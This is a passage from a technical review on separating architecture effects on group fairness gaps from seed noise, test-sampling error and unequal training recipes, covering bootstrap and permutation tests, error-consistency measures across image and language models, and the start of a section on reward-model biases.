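The most direct measurement of group gaps in a fine-tuned model is on speech. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a model with 2 billion parameters that turns speech into text. They varied the seed and one design choice, how strongly the model compresses the audio before the language model receives it. All runs began from the same released weights, so the seed could not act through the starting weights. They measured the share of words the model got wrong in each group and calculated

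normalized gap = (highest group error − lowest group error) / overall error

Six training runs with different seeds, each using 460 hours of speech, had errors within 0.04 points of one another on held-out recordings like the training data. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings from volunteers, their errors spread over 8.57 points, and the run with the lowest error on the held-out recordings had the highest. In another test set, Black speakers had the highest error of any ethnic group, and their error varied by 4.68 points between seeds. The usual 95% interval for a single run, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide.

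To compare the seed with the design choice, Ginjala and colleagues combined three seeds with three levels of compression and divided up the variation in the normalized gap:

| Groups compared | Share due to compression | Share due to seed |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 8.3% | 85.3% |
| Accent | 1.1% | 91.0% |
| Gender | 87.5% | 9.4% |
| Age | 90.8% | 4.9% |

These shares are rough, since each row comes from only nine runs. When the researchers included three more seeds at one level of compression, the seed's share for gender rose from 9.4% to 52.5%. They had chosen ethnicity as the main comparison in advance, but on the condition that the seed's effect was clearly larger than compression's, which makes a large headline figure more likely. Their p-value of 0.009 for ethnicity is also too low. Their test shuffles the seed labels within each level of compression, which allows 216 arrangements.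 Six of these leave the seed's share unchanged, so the p-value can't be lower than 6/216, or about 0.028.

A low share doesn't mean that the seed had little effect. The seed's share was low for gender because compression mattered more for gender than for ethnicity. When the researchers used the ratio of the highest group error to the lowest, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.19 for gender, not far below the 0.28 for ethnicity.

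Turning off dropout left 78% of the seed's effect on the ethnicity gap. With the starting weights also fixed, the remaining possible causes are data order and hardware behavior. The result is consistent with Ganesh and colleagues' finding in a far larger model, but Ginjala and colleagues did not control the hardware and do not name data order as the cause.

### Why some gaps move more than others

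The size of a group matters in two ways. A group with few training examples tends to get less certain predictions, so the model itself treats that group differently from run to run. A group with few test examples makes the measured gap noisy even if the model is stable, and only this problem goes away with a larger test set. Ginjala and colleagues enlarged their accent test from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings. The interval for a single run became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds hardly changed, from 1.27 to 1.22. If each recording had changed independently, the changes would have averaged out in the larger test. They must have affected many recordings in the same direction. (Most of this spread was a change in overall accuracy, which had a correlation of 0.94 with the accent ratio.)

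More training data usually reduces the seed's effect, but not reliably. With 960 hours of more varied speech, the seed mattered more than compression in only 6 of 30 comparisons, down from 23 with 460 hours. But going from 100 to 460 hours made the variation between seeds 1.37 times as large, and training for three passes instead of one also increased it. Zhou and colleagues found only a weak correlation (−0.25) between the amount of training data and the spread in accuracy. The variety of the data may matter more than the amount, but Ginjala and colleagues' test of this was inconclusive.

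Variation also tends to be larger on data unlike the training set. Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned their copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary examples, models built on different copies agreed 90% of the time. On examples designed to defeat a common shortcut, they agreed 82% of the time, and their accuracy varied by nearly 20 points. This fits the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described, and results for a group that is rare in the training data may vary in much the same way.

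The choice of measure probably explains part of why group gaps were more stable in the student models than in the face models. If the last few batches raise all of one group's scores slightly, many people near the threshold cross it at once, which changes demographic parity and equalized odds but not ABROCA. The Eedi dataset is also much larger than CelebA, which should make any measure more stable. None of these studies compared threshold and ranking measures on the same set of repeated runs, so it is unknown how much of the stability comes from the measure and how much from the data.

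## How can an effect of architecture be separated from noise and unequal training?

If a researcher trains one network of each design and finds that their group gaps differ, the architecture is only one possible reason. For any single run,

observed gap = average gap of the architecture + seed effect + test-sampling error

The average gap is the gap averaged over all possible seeds and measured on the whole population. The seed effect is how far one run's gap is from that average. Test-sampling error arises because the test set contains only part of the population. The architecture effect is the difference between two architectures' average gaps. Researchers can't observe this effect directly, so they have to estimate both kinds of noise and check whether the observed difference exceeds them.

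| Term | How to estimate it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Test-sampling error | Resample the test people and keep the trained models fixed | More test people, especially in the smallest group |
| Seed effect | Retrain with new seeds and test on the same people | More runs of each architecture |
| Architecture effect | Subtract one architecture's average over runs from the other's | (this is the quantity of interest) |

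### How large the noise is

For a gap in accuracy between groups a and b, the sampling error has a standard error of

√( pₐ(1 − pₐ)/nₐ + p_b(1 − p_b)/n_b )

where p is a group's accuracy and n its size. Suppose a model is right about 80% of 100 people and 90% of 900. The standard error is √(0.0016 + 0.0001), or about 4.1 points, so the 95% interval for the 10-point gap runs from about 2 to 18. Almost all of the error comes from the small group. Testing another 900 people from the large group would leave it at 4.1 points, while testing another 300 from the small group would cut it to 2.2.

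Now suppose gaps vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, about as much as in the most unstable case Qian and colleagues found. With three seeds per architecture, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 3 × √(1/3 + 1/3), or 2.45 points. Six runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the usual cutoff of 1.96 standard errors rises to 2.78 (from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom). The difference must therefore reach 6.8 points to be significant at the 5% level, before allowing for sampling error.

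| Seeds per architecture | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| 3 | 6.8 points |
| 5 | 4.4 points |
| 10 | 2.8 points |
| 20 | 1.9 points |

The test would detect a true difference of exactly this size only about half the time, so detecting it reliably takes more seeds than the table indicates.

Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated what seed variation does to claims that one medical imaging model beats another. They started from an earlier statistical model of such claims, which considered only the test sample, and added a term for each model's seed:

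SE² = SE(test sample)² + δ_A² + δ_B²

Here δ is the standard deviation of a model's score across seeds. They counted a claim as unsafe if there was at least a 5% chance that the two models' true order was reversed. With δ at one percentage point, they concluded that a lead has to exceed about 3 points to be safe. For classification with fewer than 300 test cases, even a 6-point lead was unsafe.

A larger test set shrinks only the first term. With an unlimited test set, the standard error would still be √2, or 1.4 points, and a safe lead would still have to be about 2.3 points. Sanchez and colleagues write that one-point leads are "highly likely" to produce false claims. This overstates their result, because their formula gives a 24% chance of a reversed order for a one-point lead with an unlimited test set. They took δ from studies with test sets of at most 188 cases and expect δ to be smaller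 on larger test sets, although variation within subgroups may remain substantial. The simulation covers overall scores, and gaps between groups can vary more.

Ginjala and colleagues give a similar rule for gaps, in which two systems with one run each must differ by 2.77 standard deviations before the difference exceeds seed variation. For the ethnicity gap in their speech model, this threshold is 0.30 on the normalized scale. They estimated the standard deviation from six runs and warn that such figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

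A single experiment can estimate all the sources of noise. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained two kinds of agent to find a red ball in a small grid world, one with a recurrent memory (an LSTM) and one without (a multilayer perceptron). Both architectures used the same 30 seeds, and every trained agent played the same 64 test maps three more times. Because every agent played every map repeatedly, an analysis of variance could separate differences between seeds, differences between maps, and luck within a single game. The LSTM's success rate was 25 percentage points higher. Luck within games accounted for a quarter of the variation in this lead across seeds, and real differences between seeds accounted for the rest. On these maps, a study would need 3 seeds to detect a true difference of 20 points, 11 for 10 points and 43 for 5 points.

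More seeds don't make up for a shortage of test cases. Estimating the lead to within 5 points would take 21 seeds on those 64 maps, but 178 seeds for the estimate to hold for new maps. In a study of group gaps, the people in the test set correspond to the maps. A researcher who trains a hundred networks but tests them all on the same 50 members of a minority still learns rather little about the minority as a whole.

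### Resampling people, labels and seeds

Comparing two models on the same people removes part of the sampling error, because some people are hard for both models to classify. Suppose two models each classify 80 of 100 people correctly. If they were tested on separate groups of 100, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be 5.7 percentage points. If they were tested on the same 100 people and disagreed about only ten of them, it would be 3.2 points.

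The paired bootstrap accounts for this without a formula. Seelaboyina and Khan (2026), in *Is a CNN–Transformer Ensemble Worth It*, used it to compare models that detect 14 findings, such as fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. They drew 2,797 patients at random, with replacement, from the 2,797 in the test set, so some patients appeared several times and others not at all. They kept each patient's images together, scored both models on the same draw, and subtracted one score from the other. After 1,000 draws, the middle 95% of the differences formed the interval. To compare group gaps, one would draw people separately within each group and subtract one model's gap from the other's. The interval applies only to the particular trained models, because the procedure doesn't retrain them.

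Dang and colleagues used a permutation test on their student models, which shuffles the group labels among the people to check whether a model treats two groups differently. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020) also uses the method to find the smallest gap that a sample of a given size can reveal, which helps an auditor decide how many people to test. The test can show that an architecture has a gap, but not that two architectures' gaps differ, even when only one gap is significant.

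One can test the difference between architectures by shuffling the architecture labels among the runs. With three runs of each, the six runs can be split into two sets of three in only 20 ways. The most extreme split and its mirror image make up 10% of these, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.10. With four runs of each, the minimum is 2/70, or about 0.03. The t-test above can reach significance with three seeds only because it assumes that gaps follow a bell curve.

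Pairing runs by seed might reduce the noise, but only if results from the same seed are positively correlated, according to *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025). There is little reason to expect the starting weights to produce this correlation between different architectures. The order of the data is more promising, because it largely determined the gap in Ganesh and colleagues' small networks, and researchers can give both architectures the same order. But Ganesh and colleagues compared only runs of the same architecture, so researchers should check the correlation before relying on it.

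The Multi-Bootstrap, which Sellam and colleagues developed for their 25 copies of BERT, resamples the runs and the test cases together:

1. Draw as many runs as there are, with replacement.
2. Draw as many test cases as there are, with replacement.
3. Average the score of the drawn runs on the drawn cases, and subtract the same average for the other model.
4. Repeat, for example 1,000 times, and use the spread of the differences as the uncertainty.

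If both models start from the same pretrained copies, each draw uses the same copies for both. Different architectures can't share copies, so each draw picks their runs separately but uses the same test cases for both. The p-value is the share of draws in which the difference has the opposite sign.

Leaving out noise from either the seeds or the test items can change the conclusion. Sellam and colleagues trained BERT on text with swapped pronouns, either in a short extra round or by retraining it fully. Full retraining gave a lower gender-bias score (0.192 against 0.256). The p-value for the difference was 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations in the test, and 0.132 when they resampled both.

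The method's mathematical guarantee holds for large numbers of runs and test cases. With three runs, resampling understates the spread between runs, so differences count as significant far too easily. In the example with a 3-point standard deviation, a difference of about 4 points would be significant, while the t-test requires 6.8. The proof also covers only scores that are averages over test cases. Sellam and colleagues expect it to extend to AUC, but ABROCA is harder because noise inflates it and resampling adds more noise.

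Each additional comparison adds a chance of a false positive. Comparing four architectures in pairs (six pairs) on five attributes, such as sex and age, takes 30 tests. Even if the architectures did not differ, an average of 1.5 of these tests would be significant at the 5% level. Holm's method corrects for this by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and comparing the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. Once one p-value fails, all larger ones fail too. With three tests and p-values of 0.004, 0.03 and 0.04, the first passes (its limit is 0.017) and the second fails (0.025), so the third also fails.

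Resampling needs enough draws to produce p-values that can remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With 1,000 draws, Seelaboyina and Khan's smallest possible p-value was 0.002. Holm's correction across all 29 of their comparisons would have required the smallest p-value to be no more than 0.0017, so no result could have been significant. They corrected within smaller families of tests instead. More draws would also have solved the problem, with little extra computation.

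### Why many small groups look unequal

A gap reported without its sign is too large on average. If the true gap were zero and the standard error 4.1 points, the average absolute gap would be 3.3 points. The problem gets worse when one number summarizes many groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that the common summaries, including the difference between the best and worst group, overstate the true inequality. For the variance between groups, the excess has a simple form:

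expected variance of the measured accuracies = true variance + average of pₖ(1 − pₖ)/nₖ

The last term is the average sampling variance of the groups. In one of their simulations, a model had a true accuracy of 80% in each of 100 groups of 50 people. The true variance between groups was therefore zero, but the formula gives an expected variance of 0.0032, or a standard deviation of 5.7 points. The best and worst groups would typically be almost 30 points apart by chance.

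The correction is to estimate each group's sampling variance, average these estimates, and subtract the result from the measured variance (setting any negative answer to zero). Bootstrap intervals need a second correction. The measured accuracies already contain sampling noise, and drawing people from each group again adds about as much noise a second time. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract nearly twice as much from each draw, the average over groups of

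2pₖ(1 − pₖ)/nₖ − pₖ(1 − pₖ)/nₖ²

In a simulation with equal group sizes and true accuracies spread from 10% to 90%, uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true variance 15% of the time, singly corrected ones 68% and doubly corrected ones 95%.

Another test of the method used a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. Without the correction, true positive rates appeared to differ across five racial groups and across eight age groups. With the correction, the intervals for both differences included zero. That doesn't show that the model treats the groups equally, since the oldest age group made up only 0.1% of the test set.

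The excess also affects comparisons between architectures, because it depends on accuracy. With groups of 50, chance alone produces a between-group standard deviation of 5.7 points at 80% accuracy but 4.2 points at 90%. An architecture that is less accurate for everyone therefore tends to look less fair on such a summary, even if neither architecture favors any group. The correction removes only sampling error, not the seed effect.

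### One recipe, or one for each architecture?

None of these tools can correct for unequal training. If two architectures were trained with different learning rates, running more seeds only gives a more precise estimate of the combined effect of design and learning rate. Unequal training was the main weakness of the heart-scan and vision-transformer studies. A paper's wording doesn't always reveal the problem. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) describes its six models as "trained with the same protocol", but one used the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a batch size of 32, while another used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 8. All six used the same single seed.

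The obvious remedy is one recipe for all architectures, but a recipe that suits one may handicap another. Seelaboyina and Khan's chest X-ray study shows how much this can matter. They fixed a shared recipe before seeing any results and used it to train five networks that had been pretrained on ordinary photographs, as well as EVA-X-S, a transformer pretrained on chest X-rays. Then they trained all six with settings based on those that the developers of EVA-X had published. The second recipe had a different error function, batches of 256 instead of 32, and a slower start, in which the learning rate rose over the first five passes through the data instead of the first one. These are the AUCs, averaged over the 14 findings:

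| Network | Shared recipe | EVA-X recipe |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 (convolutional) | 0.808 | 0.805 |
| CoAtNet-0 (convolution and attention) | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 0.792 | 0.802 |
| ResNet18 (convolutional) | 0.791 | 0.794 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 0.705 | 0.785 |
| EVA-X-S (transformer, pretrained on X-rays) | 0.798 | 0.828 |

ViT-B/16's training diverged under the shared recipe but was stable under the EVA-X recipe. It trailed DenseNet121 by 10 points with the shared recipe and by 2 with the EVA-X recipe, so someone who saw only the shared-recipe results might have concluded that this transformer performs poorly on X-rays. Lowering the shared recipe's learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.00003 was also enough to raise the model's score to 0.787. But the EVA-X recipe uses a higher learning rate, 0.00025, so the rate can't be judged separately from the batch size and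 other settings.

EVA-X-S was 1.0 point behind DenseNet121 under the shared recipe but 2.3 points ahead under the EVA-X recipe. Over three seeds with the EVA-X recipe, the standard deviation was about 0.2 points or less for both models, so differences between seeds can hardly explain the reversal. The other four networks had one seed each. The comparison under the EVA-X recipe was still not quite equal, because only EVA-X-S used learning rates that varied by layer, and its pretraining also differed.

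Seelaboyina and Khan report results by sex and age only as averages over several networks, so their study can't show how the training recipe changes the gap between groups for any one architecture. But a gap measured on the ViT-B/16 whose training diverged would clearly be weak evidence about its design.

Kumar (2026), in *When do complex-valued neural networks help?*, found a similar artifact in networks that classify radio signals. Complex-valued networks calculate with complex numbers, which suits signals that have both a strength and a phase. Kumar tried 16 combinations of settings and used the one that worked best for the complex-valued network to train the ordinary networks too. The complex-valued network led by 22.9 points, but by only 2.5 points when each kind of network used its own best combination from the same 16. The shared learning rate was so high that the first update permanently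 disabled some of the ordinary networks, which then did no better than guessing.

A shared training recipe may have been developed on the architecture that the researcher knows best. Good settings carry over to other architectures to some extent. *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* (2026) reports an average rank correlation of 0.46 between the effects of training recipes on one image architecture and on another. This correlation is too weak to assume that the best recipe for one architecture is also the best for the other.

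The argument for a shared recipe is that it makes the comparison a controlled experiment. Only the architecture changes, so a difference beyond the noise must come from the architecture, given that recipe. It also matches what happens when a developer swaps in a new model and leaves the training script alone. The experiment shows how much replacing A with B changes the gap under those settings, but the effect may vanish or reverse under others.

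Tuning each architecture separately compares them at their best, which is closer to what a careful developer would release. But the optimizer, learning rate or batch size may then differ too, and in Tan and colleagues' benchmark the choice of optimizer changed group gaps more than the size of the network did. Separate tuning can therefore show that the best version of architecture A we could find has a larger gap than the best version of B we could find, which is enough to choose between two finished models but not to identify the architecture as the cause.

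The tuning target also matters. If a researcher picks the run with the smallest gap out of 16, and gaps have a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds, the chosen run's gap will be about 5 points below average by luck alone. Tuning for accuracy on validation data mostly avoids this, and so does retraining the chosen model with new seeds before measuring its gap.

*ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a public platform for comparing language-model architectures, offers three levels of tuning, chosen by how different the architectures are and how much computing power is available. The first, which needs the least computing power, gives the new architecture the baseline's model size, amount of training data, learning rate and batch size. The second searches for the best model size and amount of data, and the third also tunes learning rate and batch size. The platform's two baselines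 both mix full attention with layers that need less computation, and fitted formulas put their best learning rates only about 10% apart at a medium scale. Sharing a learning rate between them would probably do little harm, but a convolutional network and a vision transformer are much less alike.

### A minimal design

The two architectures should receive the same information and have similar numbers of weights. Reveron-Fonseca's LSTM had four times as many weights as the perceptron, and it could also count the steps in a game, which was useful because each game ended after 32 steps and the reward shrank with time. A perceptron of the LSTM's size that received the step number as an input came within 3.3 points of the LSTM on new maps. The step number accounted for 78% of the 34-point gap between the small perceptron and the LSTM, and the extra width for 9%, so most of the architecture's apparent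 advantage came from a piece of information, as with question difficulty in AKT.

Kumar recommends reporting both the shared and the separately tuned comparison, and a small extension covers both. The researcher tunes each architecture for accuracy, with the same search space and number of trials, to get two recipes. The seeds used for tuning are then set aside. Training both architectures with both recipes, using ten new seeds for each combination, takes 40 runs. Each architecture should get the same number of runs, here 20, because uneven numbers can distort the result. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) compared designs with at least ten experiments each. Architecture explained 94% of the variation in performance after a bug fix, but 50% when each design contributed exactly ten experiments.

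If the gap between groups has a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds, 20 runs per architecture give the difference between two architectures a standard error of 0.95 points from seeds. The test set also has to be large. With 1,000 people in the smaller group, 9,000 in the larger, and predictions that differ between the architectures for about one person in ten, sampling adds a standard error of about 1.05 points. The combined standard error is 1.4 points, so a difference of about 2.8 points would be significant. The researcher would choose one measure of the gap in advance, apply the Multi-Bootstrap with runs drawn separately for each combination and the same test people for all, and use Holm's method for any other measures. Runs that diverge should be counted and reported separately, since they show how robust an architecture is to a recipe but not how large its gap is once trained.

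If the difference has the same sign and exceeds the noise under both recipes, the architecture is the likely cause on that dataset. If the difference reverses, as EVA-X-S's ranking did, there is no single architecture effect to report, and readers need the average gap for each of the four combinations of architecture and recipe. A second dataset would then show whether the effect is more general. Dooley and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that it is, since their best designs differed between the two face datasets.

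## Do different architectures mostly make the same mistakes?

If two architectures fail on nearly all the same cases, architecture may have little effect for researchers to find, however many seeds they run. Large studies of image classifiers and language models have found a lot of overlap in errors between models. This overlap is the best evidence that architecture matters less than comparisons of group gaps suggest.

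### Measuring shared errors

Two accurate models often agree by chance. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are right on 81% of cases and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency, or κ (kappa), that corrects for this:

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

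κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, and the models agree on a case if both are right or both are wrong. κ is 0 if the errors overlap as much as they would by chance, and 1 if the models fail on exactly the same cases.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give κ a more concrete meaning. If one model copies another's answers on some share of cases and otherwise answers independently with the same accuracy, κ equals that share. This works only if the accuracies match. When they are far apart, κ has to be low, because one model fails on many cases that the other gets right. κ is also noisy. Even with 400 test images, its 95% interval is about 0.2 wide, and Klein and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000.

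Geirhos and his co-authors compared 16 convolutional networks. On 160 pictures reduced to outlines, the highest κ was 0.793, between ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which differ in how many layers they have and how those layers connect. On a larger set of altered pictures, κ was 0.711 between an ordinary ResNet-50 and a recurrent network modeled on the primate visual system. Pairs of human observers averaged 0.331 on the same pictures.

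### Trivial and impossible images

Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or Impossible*, trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, then trained more networks, each time changing only the starting weights, data order, optimizer, batch size, learning rate or architecture (DenseNet-121 instead of ResNet-18). In another condition, only hardware randomness differed. κ with the original network was about 0.7 in every condition, so changing the architecture made no more difference than hardware randomness did.

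The architecture condition was run only once, with a batch size of 64 instead of 256 because of limited memory. If the smaller batch size had any effect, it should have lowered agreement, so it hardly weakens the finding. But both networks are convolutional, so the finding may not extend to other types of architecture.

Meding and colleagues attribute the agreement to the images. Thirteen of their networks were all correct on 48.2% of the 50,000 test images and all wrong on 14.3%. If every image were equally hard and the errors were independent, all 13 would be correct on fewer than 1% of the images and all wrong on practically none.

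They then compared 11 very different models, including a vision transformer, a recurrent network, CLIP and a network that looks only at small patches. Of the images, 46.0% were "trivial" (nearly every model got them right) and 11.5% were "impossible" (nearly every model got them wrong). Wrong labels explained only a small part of this.

Meding and colleagues leave open the possibility that architecture matters. When they removed the trivial and impossible images from the test set, κ fell sharply, to nearly zero for many pairs of models. They think these images had been hiding real differences between models.

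Part of that fall comes from removing images on which all the models agreed. Two networks with 69% accuracy and a κ of 0.7 disagree on about 13% of all images. If both belong to the group of 13, every one of those disagreements is among the 37.5% of images that remain, so they disagree on about a third of those images, which gives a κ of about 0.3. Two networks that differ only in their seed would show much the same fall, so low agreement on these images doesn't prove that architecture is the cause.

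### Training data and architecture

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared the effect of architecture with that of training data. Its networks include a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which the textures of paintings replace the original ones, and BagNet-9, which classifies a picture from tiny patches and ignores how they are arranged. The table gives each network's κ with an ordinary ResNet-50 on five kinds of altered pictures. The "conflict" pictures combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

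| Compared with ResNet-50 | Sketches | Stylized | Edges | Silhouettes | Conflict | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (convolutional), same data | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Vision transformer, same data | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| ResNet-50, stylized data | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| BagNet-9, same data | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.28 |

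Changing the data lowered agreement more than switching to VGG-16 or a vision transformer did. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that a dataset contains shortcuts that any network that is flexible enough will find, so networks trained on the same data make similar errors. This fits Scimeca and colleagues' finding that three architectures relied on the same cues.

BagNet-9 is an exception. It can't use cues that depend on the whole picture, and on average it agreed with ResNet-50 even less than the network trained on other data did. So architecture can matter as much as data if it prevents a network from using the usual cues. (Differences in accuracy may have lowered κ in the last two rows.)

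Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, studied 82 image models and, for most of their analysis, used only those with accuracies between 74% and 78%. They measured the share of images that only one model of a pair got right. This share was lowest for models that differed only in their starting weights, and it rose in turn for models that differed in hyperparameters, architecture, training objective and training dataset. Unlike Meding and colleagues, they found that architecture mattered more than starting weights, although their models with different architectures could also differ in hyperparameters.

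In the same study, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B3, which differ in architecture, were each more confident on the images that only they got right, but these images weren't concentrated in particular classes. CLIP, which learned from different data, did better than ResNet-50 on human-made objects and worse on nature. Where the disagreements fall matters more for group gaps than κ does, since a gap changes only if they fall unevenly across groups. The comparison of ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B3 is the most direct evidence here against a large architecture effect, but it covers only one pair of architectures and concerns kinds of object, not groups of people.

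### Language models

For language models, the best-controlled test is by Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They compared a transformer with Mamba and RWKV, two architectures that carry a running summary through the text instead of referring back to every earlier word. The models had 130 million to 169 million parameters. They trained each architecture with six seeds, using the same text in the same order for all three. From step 80 of 4,000 onward, the models' log-probabilities for words in test sentences correlated at 0.93 or more across seeds and across architectures.

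This shows that the architectures learned much the same general patterns of English. Three simple quantities explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' probabilities: how common a word is, how often it follows the preceding words, and how close its meaning is to theirs. Models can agree on all this and still differ in a stereotype that affects few words. Social biases would also have had little chance to appear, because the test sentences had no capitalized words after the first, which rules out most personal names, and the researchers excluded sentences that were likely to be toxic.

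Finished models from different developers also share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 349 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Among 71 models on another, the rate was 60%, compared with 33%. κ does not measure this, because it counts any two wrong answers as agreement, even if they differ (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*).

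On the first leaderboard, sharing an architecture raised the agreement rate by 7.6 points and sharing a developer by 6.6. Models of average accuracy that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time. The architecture figure may overstate the effect of design, since models with the same architecture often start from the same pretrained weights. Agreement also rose with accuracy. Errors in the answer key may explain some of this, since good models will tend to choose the same "wrong" answer when the key is wrong.

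Goel and colleagues likewise found in a study of 130 models that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They suggest that switching to an architecture like Mamba may not add much diversity. *The Randomness Floor* (2026) gives some contrary evidence. It measured how strongly models concentrate their probabilities on a few words in different kinds of text. The patterns of three transformer families correlated above 0.93 with one another, but only 0.58 to 0.72 with Mamba2's. The comparison did not control for size or training data, so architecture may not be the reason.

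*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a newer test on forecasting, found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Even independent forecasters' errors would correlate somewhat, because an event that nobody expects makes all their forecasts wrong in the same direction.

### Why high agreement doesn't settle the question

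κ can be high for two models with very different group gaps. Take the two models that each got 900 of 1,000 people right, with gaps of 20 points and 0. Suppose their errors overlap as far as possible. In the group of 900, model 1 is right about the same 810 people as model 2 and about 18 more. In the group of 100, model 2 is right about the same 72 people as model 1 and about 18 more. The models differ on only 36 people and agree on 96.4%, so

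κ = (0.964 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.80

This is higher than the 0.7 that Meding and colleagues found between runs of a single architecture.

The same reasoning gives a general limit. If two models have the same accuracy p, they disagree on a share (1 − κ) × 2p(1 − p) of cases, and each is right in half of these. The gaps differ most if all the cases that only model 1 gets right are in one group and all the cases that only model 2 gets right are in the other. With s as the smaller group's share of the test set,

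largest possible difference between the gaps = (1 − κ) × p(1 − p) / (s(1 − s))

For two models with 90% accuracy, this gives:

| κ | Groups of equal size | Smaller group is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.8 points | 5 points |
| 0.90 | 3.6 points | 10 points |
| 0.80 | 7.2 points | 20 points |
| 0.70 | 10.8 points | 30 points |

These are the most extreme cases. If the disagreements were spread randomly across people, the two gaps would be nearly the same. But we can't tell from a κ of 0.7 which of these situations we are in, and κ is least informative about small groups. Changing the seed can also produce as many disagreements as changing the architecture, but with different consequences. Disagreements due to the seed may favor one group in one run and another group in the next, while those due to architecture could favor the same group every time.

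In the image experiments, some models had similar overall scores but different group gaps, so disagreements between models can affect some groups more than others, though unequal training or the seed may have caused much of this. Anyone who has the predictions needed to calculate κ and knows each person's group can calculate the gaps directly.

### Cases that every model fails

The agreement does limit how much a change of architecture can achieve. Suppose every candidate model fails on the same 8% of group A and the same 20% of group B. Then none of them can exceed 80% accuracy on group B, and the gap can close only if the chosen model also gets another 12% of group A wrong.

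Shared failures can be more common in some categories than in others. In Meding and colleagues' data, about 60% of the bird pictures were trivial and fewer than 5% impossible. For tools, containers and miscellaneous objects, the figures were about 20% and 10%. A developer could make the same count for groups of people by training several architectures with several seeds and measuring what share of each group all of them get wrong.

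"Impossible" only means that every model tested so far has failed on the image, so adding more models to the comparison can only shrink the list. People shown a trivial and an impossible image side by side could tell which was which 81% of the time. The impossible images more often contained several kinds of object or showed an object in an unusual way. The remedy is therefore probably mostly outside the architecture, and clearer pictures, corrected labels or different training data may help more than another network trained on the same examples.

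Kim and colleagues simulated how shared judgments could affect job applicants. Twenty firms each picked one of 20 language models at random to rank the same résumés, and each interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interview at any firm, whereas independent random rankings would have left out about 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job. But if the models reject a suitable applicant for a reason they all share, that person gains nothing when a firm switches models.

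## Do language models and reward models trained alike differ in bias?

Developers fine-tune a language model by taking a base model, already trained on a huge amount of text, and training it further on a much smaller set of examples. Two models can therefore have the same fine-tuning but very different earlier training. Whether the same fine-tuning evens out their biases matters a good deal for reward models, because other models learn from their scores.

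A reward model reads a question and an answer and outputs one number, the reward. To build one, developers usually take a language model, replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a number, and train it on pairs of answers in which people or another model picked the better one. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the usual formula:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

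Here r is the reward. A one-point lead gives answer A a 73% chance of winning, and a three-point lead gives it a 95% chance. Training adjusts the weights so that the formula gives high probabilities to the choices in the data.

Developers then train an assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly, without letting it drift too far from its earlier behavior. In theory the result is

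new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

where β sets how much the reward counts. With β at 1, an answer whose reward is one point higher than a rival's becomes 2.7 times as likely relative to that rival. A reward model that systematically gives higher scores to some values should therefore push the assistant toward them.

### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Christian and colleagues followed up an odd result from their earlier work. They had used reward models to score every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A model based on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while one based on Llama favored variants of "Freedom", even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

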